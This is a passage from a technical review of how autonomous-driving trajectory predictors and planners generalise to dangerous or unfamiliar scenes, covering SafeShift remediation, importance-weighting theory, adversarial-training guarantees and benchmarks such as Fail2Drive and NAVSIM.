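The published table also expresses each test collision rate as a percentage above the original model's validation rate, even for remediated models, as Stoler and colleagues note in the caption. For MTR, this gap falls from 127 percent before remediation to 95.5 percent after it. The second figure compares the remediated model's rate on dangerous scenes (0.086) with the original model's rate on ordinary ones (0.044). The remediated model's own rate on ordinary scenes is 0.037, which makes the gap 132 percent. For A-VRNN, the published gap falls from 136 to 121 percent, but it is 138 percent against the remediated model's own validation rate.

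MTR collided 2.27 times as often on dangerous scenes as on ordinary ones before remediation and 2.32 times as often after it. For A-VRNN, the ratio went from 2.36 to 2.38. These ratios are calculated from rates rounded to three decimals, so the changes are too small to be meaningful. MTR's collisions fell by 16 percent on ordinary scenes and 14 percent on dangerous ones, while A-VRNN's fell by 7 and 6 percent, respectively.

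MTR had 14 fewer collisions per 1,000 predicted paths on the dangerous scenes and 7 fewer on ordinary scenes, so the benefit persisted when the models moved from the lower four-fifths of scenes to the top fifth. But the larger drop on dangerous scenes doesn't show that training with the danger score prepared the model for danger in particular. Collisions are most common in those scenes, so any change that removes roughly one in seven everywhere will remove the most there. The model could have produced this result by learning to judge conflicts better in general, or because its predictions became more cautious in all scenes.

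### The cost in accuracy

MTR's lower collision rate came with less accurate predictions. On the test set, its average displacement error rose by 20 percent, from 0.74 to 0.89 metres, and its final displacement error rose from 1.59 to 1.91 metres. Its mean average precision fell from 0.30 to 0.22. This score groups predicted paths into types, such as straight, stationary or U-turn, and penalises overlapping predictions.

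Moving from ordinary to dangerous scenes raised the original MTR's average error by only 0.02 metres and lowered its precision by 0.02. The remediation raised the error by a further 0.15 metres and lowered precision by a further 0.08. Stoler and colleagues call this second decline slight, although it is several times the first. They suspect it comes from a conflict between two goals. MTR already had a loss that trains it to assign high confidence to the best path, and the collision-aware loss may favour a different one. In the example of the car and the van, the path closest to the recording might clip a third vehicle by a few centimetres, and the new loss would then favour a less accurate path that stays clear.

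A less accurate predictor can have fewer collisions. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026), a benchmark by some of the SafeShift researchers, includes a deliberately crude predictor that receives only the ego vehicle's past movement, with no map and no other road users. On the benchmark's most dangerous scenes, it predicted a path that came within 25 centimetres of another road user in 5.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.0 percent for MTR. Its average displacement error was three times MTR's, at 3.97 metres against 1.31. The crude predictor had no information about other road users, so its lower rate can't come from predicting paths that avoid them.

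Some of the missing collisions may even be useful to a planner that relies on the predictor. If a driver might fail to stop for a pedestrian, the planner needs that path among the predictions, even when the recorded driver did stop. Training a predictor to avoid collisions with recorded tracks pushes it toward leaving that path out. Whether the remediated MTR omits such paths is unknown, but its fall in precision means that its set of predicted paths became a worse guide to what people do.

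A-VRNN's results show that collisions can fall without a loss of accuracy. Its average displacement error fell by 10 percent on the test set and 12 percent on the validation set, and its precision stayed about the same. But A-VRNN's error was high before remediation. It was 1.99 metres on the ordinary scenes of the Scoring split, while the A-VRNN trained on random scenes had an error of 1.80 metres on a mixture that included dangerous ones. Removing the top fifth of scenes from training may have hurt this weaker model, and the extra weight on moderately dangerous scenes may then have made up for the loss. The average 10 percent cut in collisions therefore covers both a strong predictor that lost accuracy and a weak one that gained it.

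### Remedies tested under another scheme

Stoler and colleagues tested the remediated models only on the Scoring split. With little new material, they could have run a cross-scheme test by retraining MTR with the remediation on the Clusters split and checking whether it collided less on the held-out groups. They could also have run a milder version with their five variants of the score, using one variant for the training weights and another to select the test scenes. They used the variants only to test MTR without remediation.

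The study also tests a method that Ye, Zhou and Wang proposed for helping predictors on unfamiliar roads, which expresses every position as distance along the lane and distance to its side. On the Scoring split, it lowered MTR's test collision rate by 1 percent and raised A-VRNN's by 4 percent. Stoler and colleagues suspect that lane-based positions hurt more than they help for pedestrians and cyclists, who often aren't in a lane. The method seems not to transfer from unfamiliar roads to dangerous scenes, but the results don't include it on the Clusters split, so it might not have worked on Waymo's mixed traffic under any split. A-VRNN's 6 percent improvement also looks modest beside the 4 percent rise in its collision rate here.

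No one seems to have independently replicated the SafeShift remediation, although several later projects have used its score. In *SEAL*, Stoler and colleagues tested reinforcement-learning drivers on real scenes found with the score. In *ScenarioCharacterization*, Navarro and colleagues scored scenes from three datasets but did not train predictors on them.

*ControlledShifts* comes closest to repeating the first half of the experiment. Navarro and colleagues used about 45,000 Waymo scenes, recalculated the danger score from the ego vehicle's point of view and held out the highest-scoring 15 percent. MTR's collision rate rose from 0.055 on ordinary scenes to 0.070 on the held-out ones, an increase of 27.5 percent. The rates for the other three established predictors rose by 21 to 45 percent. SafeShift also found an increase for MTR, but a much larger one of 127 percent. The two figures aren't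 directly comparable, because *ControlledShifts* measures the share of scenes with at least one near or actual collision, however many occur. It also used a smaller MTR and trained each model only once.

The benchmark also held out scenes with unusual road layouts. Collision rates there fell or stayed about the same for all four predictors, much as in the Clusters split, even though displacement errors rose. The danger test and the road-layout test had 9 percent of their combined scenes in common. Two random selections of 15 percent each would have about 8 percent of their combined scenes in common, so the scenes chosen for danger were barely more likely than others to have unusual road layouts. A remedy that works on one test could easily fail on the other.

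Three of the SafeShift researchers later criticised their own type of split. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) argue that a single score mixes many attributes of a scene, which makes results hard to interpret. They also argue that remedies are often tailored to specific settings, in a discussion that covers SafeShift's collision-aware loss. They instead give each road user two labels, one for its own situation, such as its speed and lane, and one for the traffic around it. In their easier test, every label occurs in training but the held-out pairs of labels do not. In the harder one, at least one label in each held-out pair is new. MTR's displacement errors were on average 5.0 percent higher on the held-out pairs in the easier test and 14.7 percent higher in the harder one. The two test sets were similarly difficult for a simple forecasting method, relative to their validation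 sets, so the larger increase in the harder test probably comes from its less familiar combinations.

*LongComp* also proposes a new remedy, which adds a network of reusable modules to MTR and trains it to predict how difficult each case will be. The published gaps shrink to 2.8 and 11.5 percent, but, as in SafeShift, they compare the improved model's errors on new combinations with the original model's errors on familiar ones. Measured against the improved model's own errors on familiar combinations, the gap grows from 5.0 to about 7.2 percent in the easier test and shrinks only to about 12.8 percent in the harder one. Errors on new combinations fell in both tests, but in the easier one they fell by less than errors on familiar combinations did. Stoler and colleagues did not try the SafeShift remedy on the new splits or the new remedy on the SafeShift split, so each has results only on the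 splits it was designed for.

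## When a gain should carry over to a different scoring scheme

Even without a test of the SafeShift remedy under another team's definition of danger, we can expect some of the gain to carry over because two schemes select some of the same scenes. Any further gain depends on what the model learned.

### What overlap alone would carry over

Suppose schemes A and B each select a fifth of the scenes in a dataset, and 40 percent of B's scenes are also in A's selection. After a model is trained with A, collisions on A's scenes fall by 14 percent, as they did for MTR in the SafeShift experiment. If the model improved only on A's scenes, collisions on B's scenes would fall by 0.4 × 14, or 5.6 percent. If it improved equally on all scenes, they would fall by 14 percent.

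The 5.6 percent figure assumes that all the scenes in B's selection had the same collision rate before training. Scenes that both danger scores flag probably have a higher collision rate than scenes that only one flags. If the shared scenes had twice the collision rate of the others, they would account for 57 percent of the collisions in B's selection, and the overall fall would be 8 percent. Training could also make the model worse on B's other scenes. With equal starting rates, a 5 percent rise in collisions there would shrink the overall fall to 2.6 percent, and a rise of just over 9 percent would cancel it.

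A fall in collisions on B's scenes can therefore come entirely from scenes that A also selected. Scenes that only B selected are more informative, because collisions there would stay the same in the first case and fall by 14 percent in the second. MTR's results look more like the second case, since its collisions also fell by 16 percent on scenes with low SafeShift scores.

Distinguishing 5.6 percent from 14 percent requires roughly 1,100 collisions per model, assuming that collisions occur independently and that the difference must be at least twice its standard error. At one collision for every ten predicted paths, that is about 11,000 paths per model. Testing both models on the same scenes lowers the requirement, but a few hundred simulated drives would rarely be enough.

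### A limit that fails where the schemes differ

There is a general formula for how badly a model can do under B, given how it does under A. Let p(x) be the probability that scheme A draws scene x, q(x) the probability that B draws it, and L(x) the model's collision rate on that scene. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, set out the standard identity behind it: the average of L under B equals the average of (q/p) × L under A. Replacing the ratio q/p with its largest value, M, gives an upper limit:

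collision rate under B ≤ M × collision rate under A

In a dataset of 1,000 scenes, schemes A and B might each rank 200 as critical, with 80 in common. Scheme A draws half of its training examples from its 200 scenes and half from the other 800, while B draws only from its 200. The ratio of B's sampling probability to A's is then 2 for the shared scenes and 8 for the other 120 in B's selection, so M is 8. If the model's collision rate under A is 0.07, its rate under B can't exceed 0.56. Cutting the rate under A by 14 percent lowers that limit to 0.48. Both limits are too high to be of much use, and a lower limit doesn't show that the actual rate under B has fallen.

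If A draws only from its own 200 scenes, the formula gives no limit, because p is zero for the 120 scenes that only B selects and the ratio is therefore infinite. A model could avoid every collision on A's scenes and still collide in all 120 of the others.

The same restriction applies to distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that train a model for the worst case among distributions close to the training data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, point out that these methods consider only distributions over the training examples. Such a method could prepare a model for traffic with more cut-ins and fewer merges than it trained on, but it can't add pedestrians if the training scenes contain none.

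A model may still do well on scenes that A never selects, because real models usually respond to similar scenes in similar ways. The formula treats every scene as unrelated to the others, so a result for a cut-in at 20 m/s provides no information about one at 20.1 m/s. A useful guarantee would need an assumption about how quickly a model's errors can change as the scene changes, which is hard to justify for a neural network.

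### Why extra weight on hard scenes can have little effect

Weighting training examples affects a small model because it can't fit them all. A straight line fitted to points on a curve misses some of them, and giving one point more weight moves the line closer to it. A large neural network can often fit all of its training examples, in which case it doesn't have to fit some worse to fit others better.

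Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using 5,000 of each. In training, they counted mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. This weighting changed the networks' answers early in training, as intended. But after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the networks trained with it were indistinguishable from those trained without it. Byrd and Lipton found the same with a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

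L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The influence of the weights therefore depends on settings that developers usually choose for other reasons.

Zhai and colleagues prove a related result for models that predict numbers, as trajectory predictors do. In a linear model with squared error, each training step changes the parameters θ as follows:

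new θ = θ − η × Σ qᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ the correct answer, f(xᵢ) the model's answer, qᵢ the weight on that example and η the step size. The weights change how much each input contributes to a step, but every step is still a combination of the same inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent and the model has more parameters than examples, these steps can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example exactly. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore produces those same parameters.

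They extend the result, approximately, to very wide neural networks. It also covers weights that change during training, provided they settle at positive values, so it includes methods that keep adding weight to whichever examples the model finds hard. Regularization makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a separate theoretical explanation of why the effect of weights fades, as Byrd and Lipton observed. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still describes weights as becoming less effective over long training.

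This could explain why SafeShift's danger score alone did not reduce MTR's collisions. But the proof requires the training error to reach zero, and a trajectory predictor may never get close, because drivers in nearly identical situations act differently. Weighting also seems to work in some driving research. Guillen-Perez's reinforcement-learning drivers had far fewer collisions when training sampled high-scoring examples more often, which also gives those examples more weight. Such drivers learn from estimates of future reward that keep changing, so they may never reach the state the proof describes.

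Where the weights lose their effect, a model weighted by scheme A ends up almost the same as one weighted by scheme B. Its performance then doesn't depend on the choice of scheme, but only because neither scheme changed the model much.

### Learning to beat one opponent

Generated attacks add new examples to the training data, so the proof about reweighting doesn't cover them. A driver trained on them may learn to handle only one particular attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind at a given point always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north there. When the wind stops or comes from the south, this habit may make it fall. Likewise, a driver whose attackers always cut in from the left might learn to drift right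 whenever a car pulls alongside.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots. The adversary was a second neural network that added its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength. They repeated the training from several random starting points and then swapped the adversaries between runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from the other runs, even though the same procedure had produced them all. Robots trained against three adversaries, with one picked at random for each attempt, coped with the swap.

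This could have meant that the three adversaries were simply weaker, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots with altered friction and no adversary. The average rewards were:

| Robot | No adversary in training | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

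Training against even a single adversary can help elsewhere, as it nearly doubled the Hopper's reward in one set of tests. In another set, which varied both mass and friction, training against one adversary lowered the Hopper's reward by 7 percent, while training against three raised it by 73 percent. The number of adversaries made little difference to the Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why several adversaries help.

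The failure after the swap matters for driving because many same-scheme tests would miss it. Attacking held-out scenes with the generator used in training is like testing a robot against the adversary it trained with. If the generator learns its attacks, a team could retrain it from a new random starting point and test the driver against the result. This test is less demanding than a cross-scheme test, but the robots trained against a single adversary failed the equivalent.

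Training against one kind of attack can also make a model worse at handling others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to withstand five types of deliberate distortion and tested them against all five at several strengths, 32 attacks in total. One type, the elastic attack, warps a picture by shifting parts of it slightly. Training against strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against those attacks and lowered it against every other type.

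Other training attacks transferred better. One common attack limits how much each pixel can change, while another limits the total change across the image. Training on the whole-image attack gave slightly lower accuracy against the per-pixel attack than training on the per-pixel attack itself, but higher accuracy against everything else. Kang and colleagues also warn that testing at only one attack strength can hide a failure to transfer. The same could happen in driving, where the severity of scenarios varies greatly between generators.

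The studies of robots and image classifiers don't measure how common these failures are among driving models. Cut-ins from two generators obey the same physics, so a driving model may carry over more between them than an image classifier would between two kinds of distortion. But *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) cites the robot study and argues that a driving model can overfit to particular kinds of collision when its attacker pursues nothing else.

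### The guarantee behind ADV-0

That paper introduces ADV-0, which trains a driver and an attacker in alternation, and it offers a mathematical guarantee about real traffic. The attacker is a scenario generator that starts as a copy of the "prior", a model of ordinary traffic trained on Waymo recordings, and then learns to lower the driver's reward. Theorem 3.2 puts a floor under the driver's performance in the real world:

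J(real) ≥ J(attacker) − [√2 × γ × V / (1 − γ)] × √D

- J is the driver's expected return, meaning its total reward over a drive, with later rewards counting for less.
- γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose value. ADV-0 uses 0.99.
- V is the highest value the total can reach.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker and the prior, a measure of how far the attacker has moved from ordinary traffic.

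Suppose V is 50 and D is 0.1. The multiplier in brackets is then about 7,000 and the square root of D is about 0.32, so the penalty is about 2,200. ADV-0's drivers earned an average of 46 in the paper's tests, so the guaranteed return is about −2,170, whereas a driver that crashes immediately loses only about 10 points. A V of 50 is also too low under the paper's definition, which is the largest reward for a single step divided by 1 − γ. Reaching the destination earns 10 points in one step, so V should be at least 1,000 and the penalty more than 44,000.

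With V at 50, the penalty drops below 46 only if D is less than about 0.00004. The attacker's behavior could then differ from ordinary traffic in fewer than one path in 200.

Part of the problem is the type of proof, which builds on the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how much a driver's return can change when the behaviour of its surroundings changes. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual version lets errors accumulate from step to step until they exceed the total probability available, and derives the tightest limit possible from the same information. With a divergence of 0.1 at every step, the new formula reduces the penalty from 2,200 to about 48, which is still more than the average return. In the paper's worst case, a small error at each step can send the driver to a state where it earns nothing more, as a crash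 would.

A tighter limit is available for ADV-0's own simulator, although the paper doesn't use it. The proof allows the traffic to depart from the prior at every step, whereas ADV-0 picks the attacking vehicle's path once per scene. With a divergence of 0.1, the probability of any event under the attacker can differ from its probability under the prior by at most 0.22. If returns range over 50 points, the average return can differ by at most 50 × 0.22, or about 11. The floor would then be near 35, which is high enough to be informative about the driver. It still couldn't show that ADV-0 is the better method, because the average returns in the paper's comparison of training methods ranged only from about 39 to 46.

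### Where real traffic enters the proof

All of these penalties measure the distance between the attacker and the prior, so they don't account for any difference between the prior and real traffic. The paper's appendix assumes that the prior provides a "high-fidelity approximation of the real-world dynamics" and then uses the prior in place of real traffic for the rest of the proof.

This assumption's importance is clearest when the attacker is identical to the prior, which makes D zero and removes the penalty. The theorem would then guarantee that the driver does at least as well on real roads as in simulated ordinary traffic, however poor the simulation. Without the assumption, the formula needs a second penalty for the gap between the prior and real traffic. If a tenth of real encounters had no counterpart in the prior, the once-per-scene limit above would have to fall by up to another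 5 points. The paper doesn't estimate this gap.

The appendix calls the assumption strong and restricts the guarantee to rare but plausible events that the traffic model can represent. It also describes "real" traffic more broadly, as any distribution within a set distance of the prior, including the dangerous tail. But the attacker and the dangerous tail could both be close to the prior and still differ from it in different ways. The attacker might mostly generate cut-ins, for example, while the real danger comes from cars running red lights. A valid penalty would have to include both distances from the prior.

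Even if the prior matched real traffic perfectly, the theorem would apply only to average performance across ordinary driving. Critical scenes are so rare that a driver could fail in all of them and keep a high average. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply fewer collisions in the scenes another scoring scheme selects.

The theorem does give a reason to keep an attacker realistic. Harder attacks may expose more of a driver's weaknesses, but the further they move from ordinary traffic, the less a good result against them implies about real roads. The appendix describes ADV-0's training only as a practical substitute for maximising the guaranteed return directly.

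The theorem doesn't give a reason to use an attacker. If the prior matched real traffic, training on the prior itself would carry no penalty. One argument for attackers is that ordinary traffic contains too few hazards to learn from efficiently. The other is that practice against attacks might help with real hazards that the traffic model gets wrong. The theorem assumes the model gets none wrong, so evidence for this second benefit has to come from tests on hazards from another source.

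## How out-of-distribution tests for driving are designed

Researchers have tested driving models on hazards from sources that range from nearly the same as the training source to entirely different. The table lists the common test designs roughly in order of how much changes between training and test.

| Test scenes | What is new | What often stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes from the training generator | The route or starting scene | How the hazard arises |
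| Another map, city or recording | The roads and surroundings | The kinds of hazard |
| The top of a danger score | How severe the scenes are by that score | The dataset, and the score if training also used it |
| Attacks from another generator | How the attacker chooses its path | The simulator and the recorded scenes it alters |
| Recordings mined by another rule | The definition of danger | The dataset |
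| New types of hazard | What the model has to recognise or do | The simulator |

### New routes, same conflicts

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates driving scenes in CARLA by controlling the traffic around the ego vehicle. It searches for scenes where a crash is physically avoidable but the driving model crashes anyway. One score uses gaps, speeds and braking limits to estimate whether a collision is still avoidable, and a small network estimates how close the driving model is to crashing. The generator maximizes the estimated crash risk while keeping the avoidability score above a threshold.

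Ruan and colleagues used eight types of conflict, such as lane changes and unprotected left turns, with ten fixed routes for each. For each type, they fine-tuned a separate copy of a reinforcement-learning driver on scenes from routes 1 to 8 and tested it on routes 9 and 10. The share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 0.854 to 0.072 on average.

This driver receives only four numbers: the distance to its next waypoint, its speed, its rate of turning, and whether there is a vehicle in front. It cannot tell how fast a car is approaching from the side. Its collision rate against red-light runners fell from 0.750 to zero, probably because it learned speeds and timing that suit that conflict rather than how to track the other car. Using a separate copy of the driver for each scenario type makes such behavior easier to learn.

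The test also went slightly beyond the training generator, since the roughly 40 test scenes for each type came from more than one generator. That number would fit ten scenes per route from ScenePilot and ten from ChatScene, an earlier generator that writes scenarios as code. If each supplied half, the fine-tuned driver's collision rate on ChatScene's half was at most 0.144, even if all its collisions happened there. Under the same split, the original driver's rate on that half was at least 0.708, so some of the gain would have carried over to ChatScene's scenarios.

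Fine-tuning on ChatScene's scenes instead gave an average collision rate of 0.134 on the same pool. The better training source depended on the type of conflict. For lane changes, the collision rate was 0.125 after training on ScenePilot and 0.550 after training on ChatScene. For obstacles on a straight road, it was 0.200 with ScenePilot and 0.050 with ChatScene.

Each copy was tested only on the type of conflict it had trained on. Running the lane-change copy on the existing red-light scenes would have tested it on a new hazard.

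### New places can be easier

A split by place keeps whole districts, cities or simulated towns out of training. A milder split, by recording, assigns each drive entirely to training or to testing. Otherwise, the training and test sets might contain clips from the same drive that show the same cars a few seconds apart.

New roads don't necessarily make driving harder. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli et al., 2026) trained a planner on simulated city streets and roundabouts in Parma, where it averaged about 23 km/h. It then tested the planner on highways with speeds up to 90 km/h and in city districts it had not trained on. The planner collided in 2.75 percent of these episodes, compared with 3.75 percent in the familiar areas. The paper explains that highways involve fewer merges, tight turns and close encounters. The planner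 held its lane less precisely at high speed, but this caused few collisions.

The difference between the two rates could also be chance. The design has 400 familiar episodes and 100 unfamiliar ones, and with those numbers the gap would have to be nearly four percentage points to stand out from luck. (A rate of 2.75 percent is also impossible in a single run of 100 episodes, so the published figure may average several runs.)

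Tests in new places mainly guard against planners scoring well by memorizing locations. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) checked whether such memorization raises scores on two popular benchmarks. For NAVSIM's second version, they removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested a camera-based planner only in that city. It scored 42.7, compared with 39.0 when the training data included Pittsburgh. For Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes, they removed two towns from the training data. The planner succeeded on 27.7 percent of routes in those towns, compared with 24.1 percent when it had trained on them. Memorized locations therefore don't seem to explain this planner's scores.

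### High scores without seeing the traffic

A benchmark can include new roads and still require little reaction to other road users. Löwens and colleagues measured how much reaction was needed by replacing the planner's camera input with stored summaries of images from earlier drives past the same spot. These summaries could convey the road layout and how crowded the place usually is, but not where any car was at that moment. The planner also received the vehicle's current speed, acceleration and navigation command.

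On the first version of NAVSIM, this planner scored 91.1 out of 100. The same design scored 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 without cameras or memories. With a detailed map in place of the memories, it scored 86.6. A planner could therefore get most of the score without seeing the current traffic.

NAVSIM evaluates a single planned path over four seconds. If the recorded driver has already started braking for a red light, the starting speed and acceleration reflect the braking, and the planner only has to continue it. The planner without cameras also drove more cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense. This kept its collision score close to the camera-based planner's but reduced its progress somewhat.

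Longer closed-loop tests were much harder for the planner with memories than for the one with cameras. On Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill, the planner with memories succeeded on 9.5 percent of routes, compared with 30.5 percent for the one with cameras. RealEngine, a simulator with realistic images, includes 21 tests that add a road user to a recorded scene. The planner with memories scored 28.1 there and the one with cameras 53.8. The gap was much smaller on HUGSIM, another realistic simulator, where the two planners scored 32.2 and 36.4 even though episodes lasted up to 56 seconds. Löwens and colleagues point out that HUGSIM's 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes.

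A higher NAVSIM score after extra training on hard scenarios could come from better use of road layout or more cautious driving, rather than better reactions to traffic. Planners with and without a view of the traffic scored only 2.6 points apart, so better reactions would barely change the score. Testing in places that weren't used for training doesn't solve this, because a planner can see the layout of a new road through its cameras. As Löwens and colleagues argue, the test has to include road users that force the planner to react.

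### Changing what counts as danger

When scenes are split by score, as in SafeShift, the same formula ranks both the training and test scenes. Testing on attacks from a different generator, or on recordings mined in a different way, weakens or removes this link between training and test data, depending on what the two sources have in common.

Different scenario generators can share components and source data. *SEAL* tested its drivers on attacks from two other generators, CAT and GOOSE. CAT and SEAL both choose an attacker's path from candidates proposed by the same pretrained predictor, DenseTNT, although they rank the candidates differently and SEAL's attacker can later react to the ego vehicle. GOOSE learns its attacks by reinforcement learning. A gain that appears against CAT but not GOOSE might therefore reflect familiarity with DenseTNT's paths. All three generators altered the same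 collection of recorded scenes, so the roads and background traffic were also similar.

For camera-based planners, the hazard must also appear in the images, so simulators such as NeuroNCAP insert a rendered vehicle into a recorded drive. Switching to a different scenario generator therefore changes how hazards look as well as how they move.

Some tests replace artificial attacks with recorded scenes selected by a different rule. *SEAL* includes one such test, which uses scenes with high SafeShift scores. Real road users created the hazards in these scenes, but the original drivers nearly always got through them safely, so few of the conflicts end badly.

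The choice of hard scenes can greatly affect how much a change appears to improve a planner. *SAH-Drive* (2025) combined Pluto, a learned planner, with PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules. With simulated traffic that reacted to the ego vehicle, the combination scored 35 percent higher than Pluto alone on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. It scored only 2 percent higher on interPlan, a set with different hazards.

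The simulated traffic also affects results. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's reactive traffic with its own simulation and reran the same planners. The rankings changed, and the changes in success and progress were largest on Test14-hard. A cross-scheme test that also uses a different simulator therefore can't show which change caused a loss of performance.

### New kinds of hazard

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, which adds hazards such as jaywalkers, construction zones and blocked lanes to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed scored 92 on common scenes and 42 on interPlan, the highest interPlan score of any planner tested. It can't have overfitted to training data in the usual way because people wrote its rules. It often stopped behind obstacles because it could not change lanes, and it checks only two seconds ahead, which was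 too short to avoid some jaywalkers. A planner's score can therefore drop sharply on new hazards because it lacks an ability or because the test is harder, even if no training data was involved.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tries to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty by testing on paired routes. The benchmark has 100 pairs in one CARLA town, with an average route length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and destination, but one contains a standard CARLA situation, or none, and the other adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes. For example, a deer might cross the road instead of a pedestrian. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios.

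They tested seven learned models, each with three random seeds. The average success rate fell from about 63 percent on the familiar routes to 48 percent on the changed ones. Measured against each model's own success rate on the familiar routes, the drop averaged 22.8 percent. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula for this relative change as 100 × (changed − familiar) / familiar.

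The 17 classes fall into four categories, which require new behaviour (such as waiting at a blocked road), steering around an unfamiliar obstacle, braking for an unfamiliar object, or ignoring something harmless. The last four columns below give the relative change in a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which deducts points for infractions.

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change | New behaviour | Steering | Braking | Ignoring |
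|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −30.6% | −1.4% | −10.3% | +3.6% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −67.9% | +84.2% | +4.6% | −4.7% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −34.0% | +47.9% | −9.6% | −8.4% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −46.6% | −27.1% | −5.6% | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −64.2% | −32.2% | −9.0% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −43.9% | −30.6% | −7.8% | −2.2% |
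| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −59.7% | −44.4% | −6.2% | −13.7% |

Relative changes can mislead when a model's starting score is low. UniAD's 84 percent gain in steering, for example, is a rise from about 7 to 13 points out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore base their analysis on the four strongest models, whose scores fell by an average of 53.6 percent on new behaviour, 33.6 percent on steering and 7.2 percent on braking. The average fall for ignoring harmless objects works out to 4.4 percent.

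The model with the smallest relative loss isn't necessarily the safest choice. Orion had the smallest relative loss overall but succeeded on only 46 percent of the changed routes, while TransFuser++ had twice the relative loss and succeeded on 61 percent.

#### Blocked roads and missing signs

In one class of test scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its combined score fell by 69.5 percent. TransFuser++, which has a laser scanner as well as cameras, lost 26.7 percent. In one case, it detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed. A more extreme class puts a large wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four strong models' scores fell from around 100 to zero, including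 TransFuser++'s, even though its laser scanner measures distance and isn't affected by a printed picture.

Tests with construction sites showed which cues made the models change lanes. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when the sign remained but the traffic cones were missing. The construction site still blocked the lane in both cases, so these models had apparently learned to respond to a particular arrangement of objects.

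The large loss on new behaviour may also partly reflect harder routes, because all four classes in this category compare a hazard with an easier situation. A blocked road is compared with the same road without an obstacle, and a construction site with a crossing pedestrian is compared with a site without one. Even a model trained on blocked roads might therefore do somewhat worse on the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues partly address this with a rule-based driver that they extended to handle the new scenarios. It lost only 1.8 percent of its success rate, so the routes are solvable, but this small loss may understate their added difficulty because the driver's rules were written for them.

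#### Braking for unfamiliar objects

The braking category is a cleaner comparison because both routes in a pair usually require the same manoeuvre. The models had learned to stop for pedestrians, and much of that ability transferred to animals. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to upright animals with visible legs, such as deer and zebras, and often misclassified or missed pigs and crocodiles. The transfer seems to depend on how closely an animal resembles a pedestrian rather than on a general rule about objects in the road.

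Stickers and snow on stop signs had little effect on three of the four strong models. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but often stopped too far from the line, which raised its rate of stop-sign infractions from 6 to 33 percent. In another class of scenarios, an ordinary car took the right of way at a junction, instead of the emergency vehicle used in standard CARLA scenarios. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often with the ordinary car than with the emergency vehicle, although both vehicles moved in much the same way.

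A model that brakes correctly for a new object may still fail to steer around one. An average over all hazards would hide this difference, as would a remediation study that tested only pedestrians and animals. Fail2Drive measures how much the performance of finished models drops on new hazards, not whether extra training helped. To measure transfer, a team would have to run a model on the changed routes before and after remediation. Comparing only the drop in performance between familiar and changed routes could mislead, because the drop would grow if remediation improved the familiar routes more than the changed ones, even though both had improved.

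#### Hazards that nobody has listed

Fail2Drive tests models on scenarios that are new to them but known to the people who designed the test. Safety engineers consider the difference between known and unknown scenarios important. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, and it has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain that developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a limit set in advance. The standard recommends methods such as exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period.

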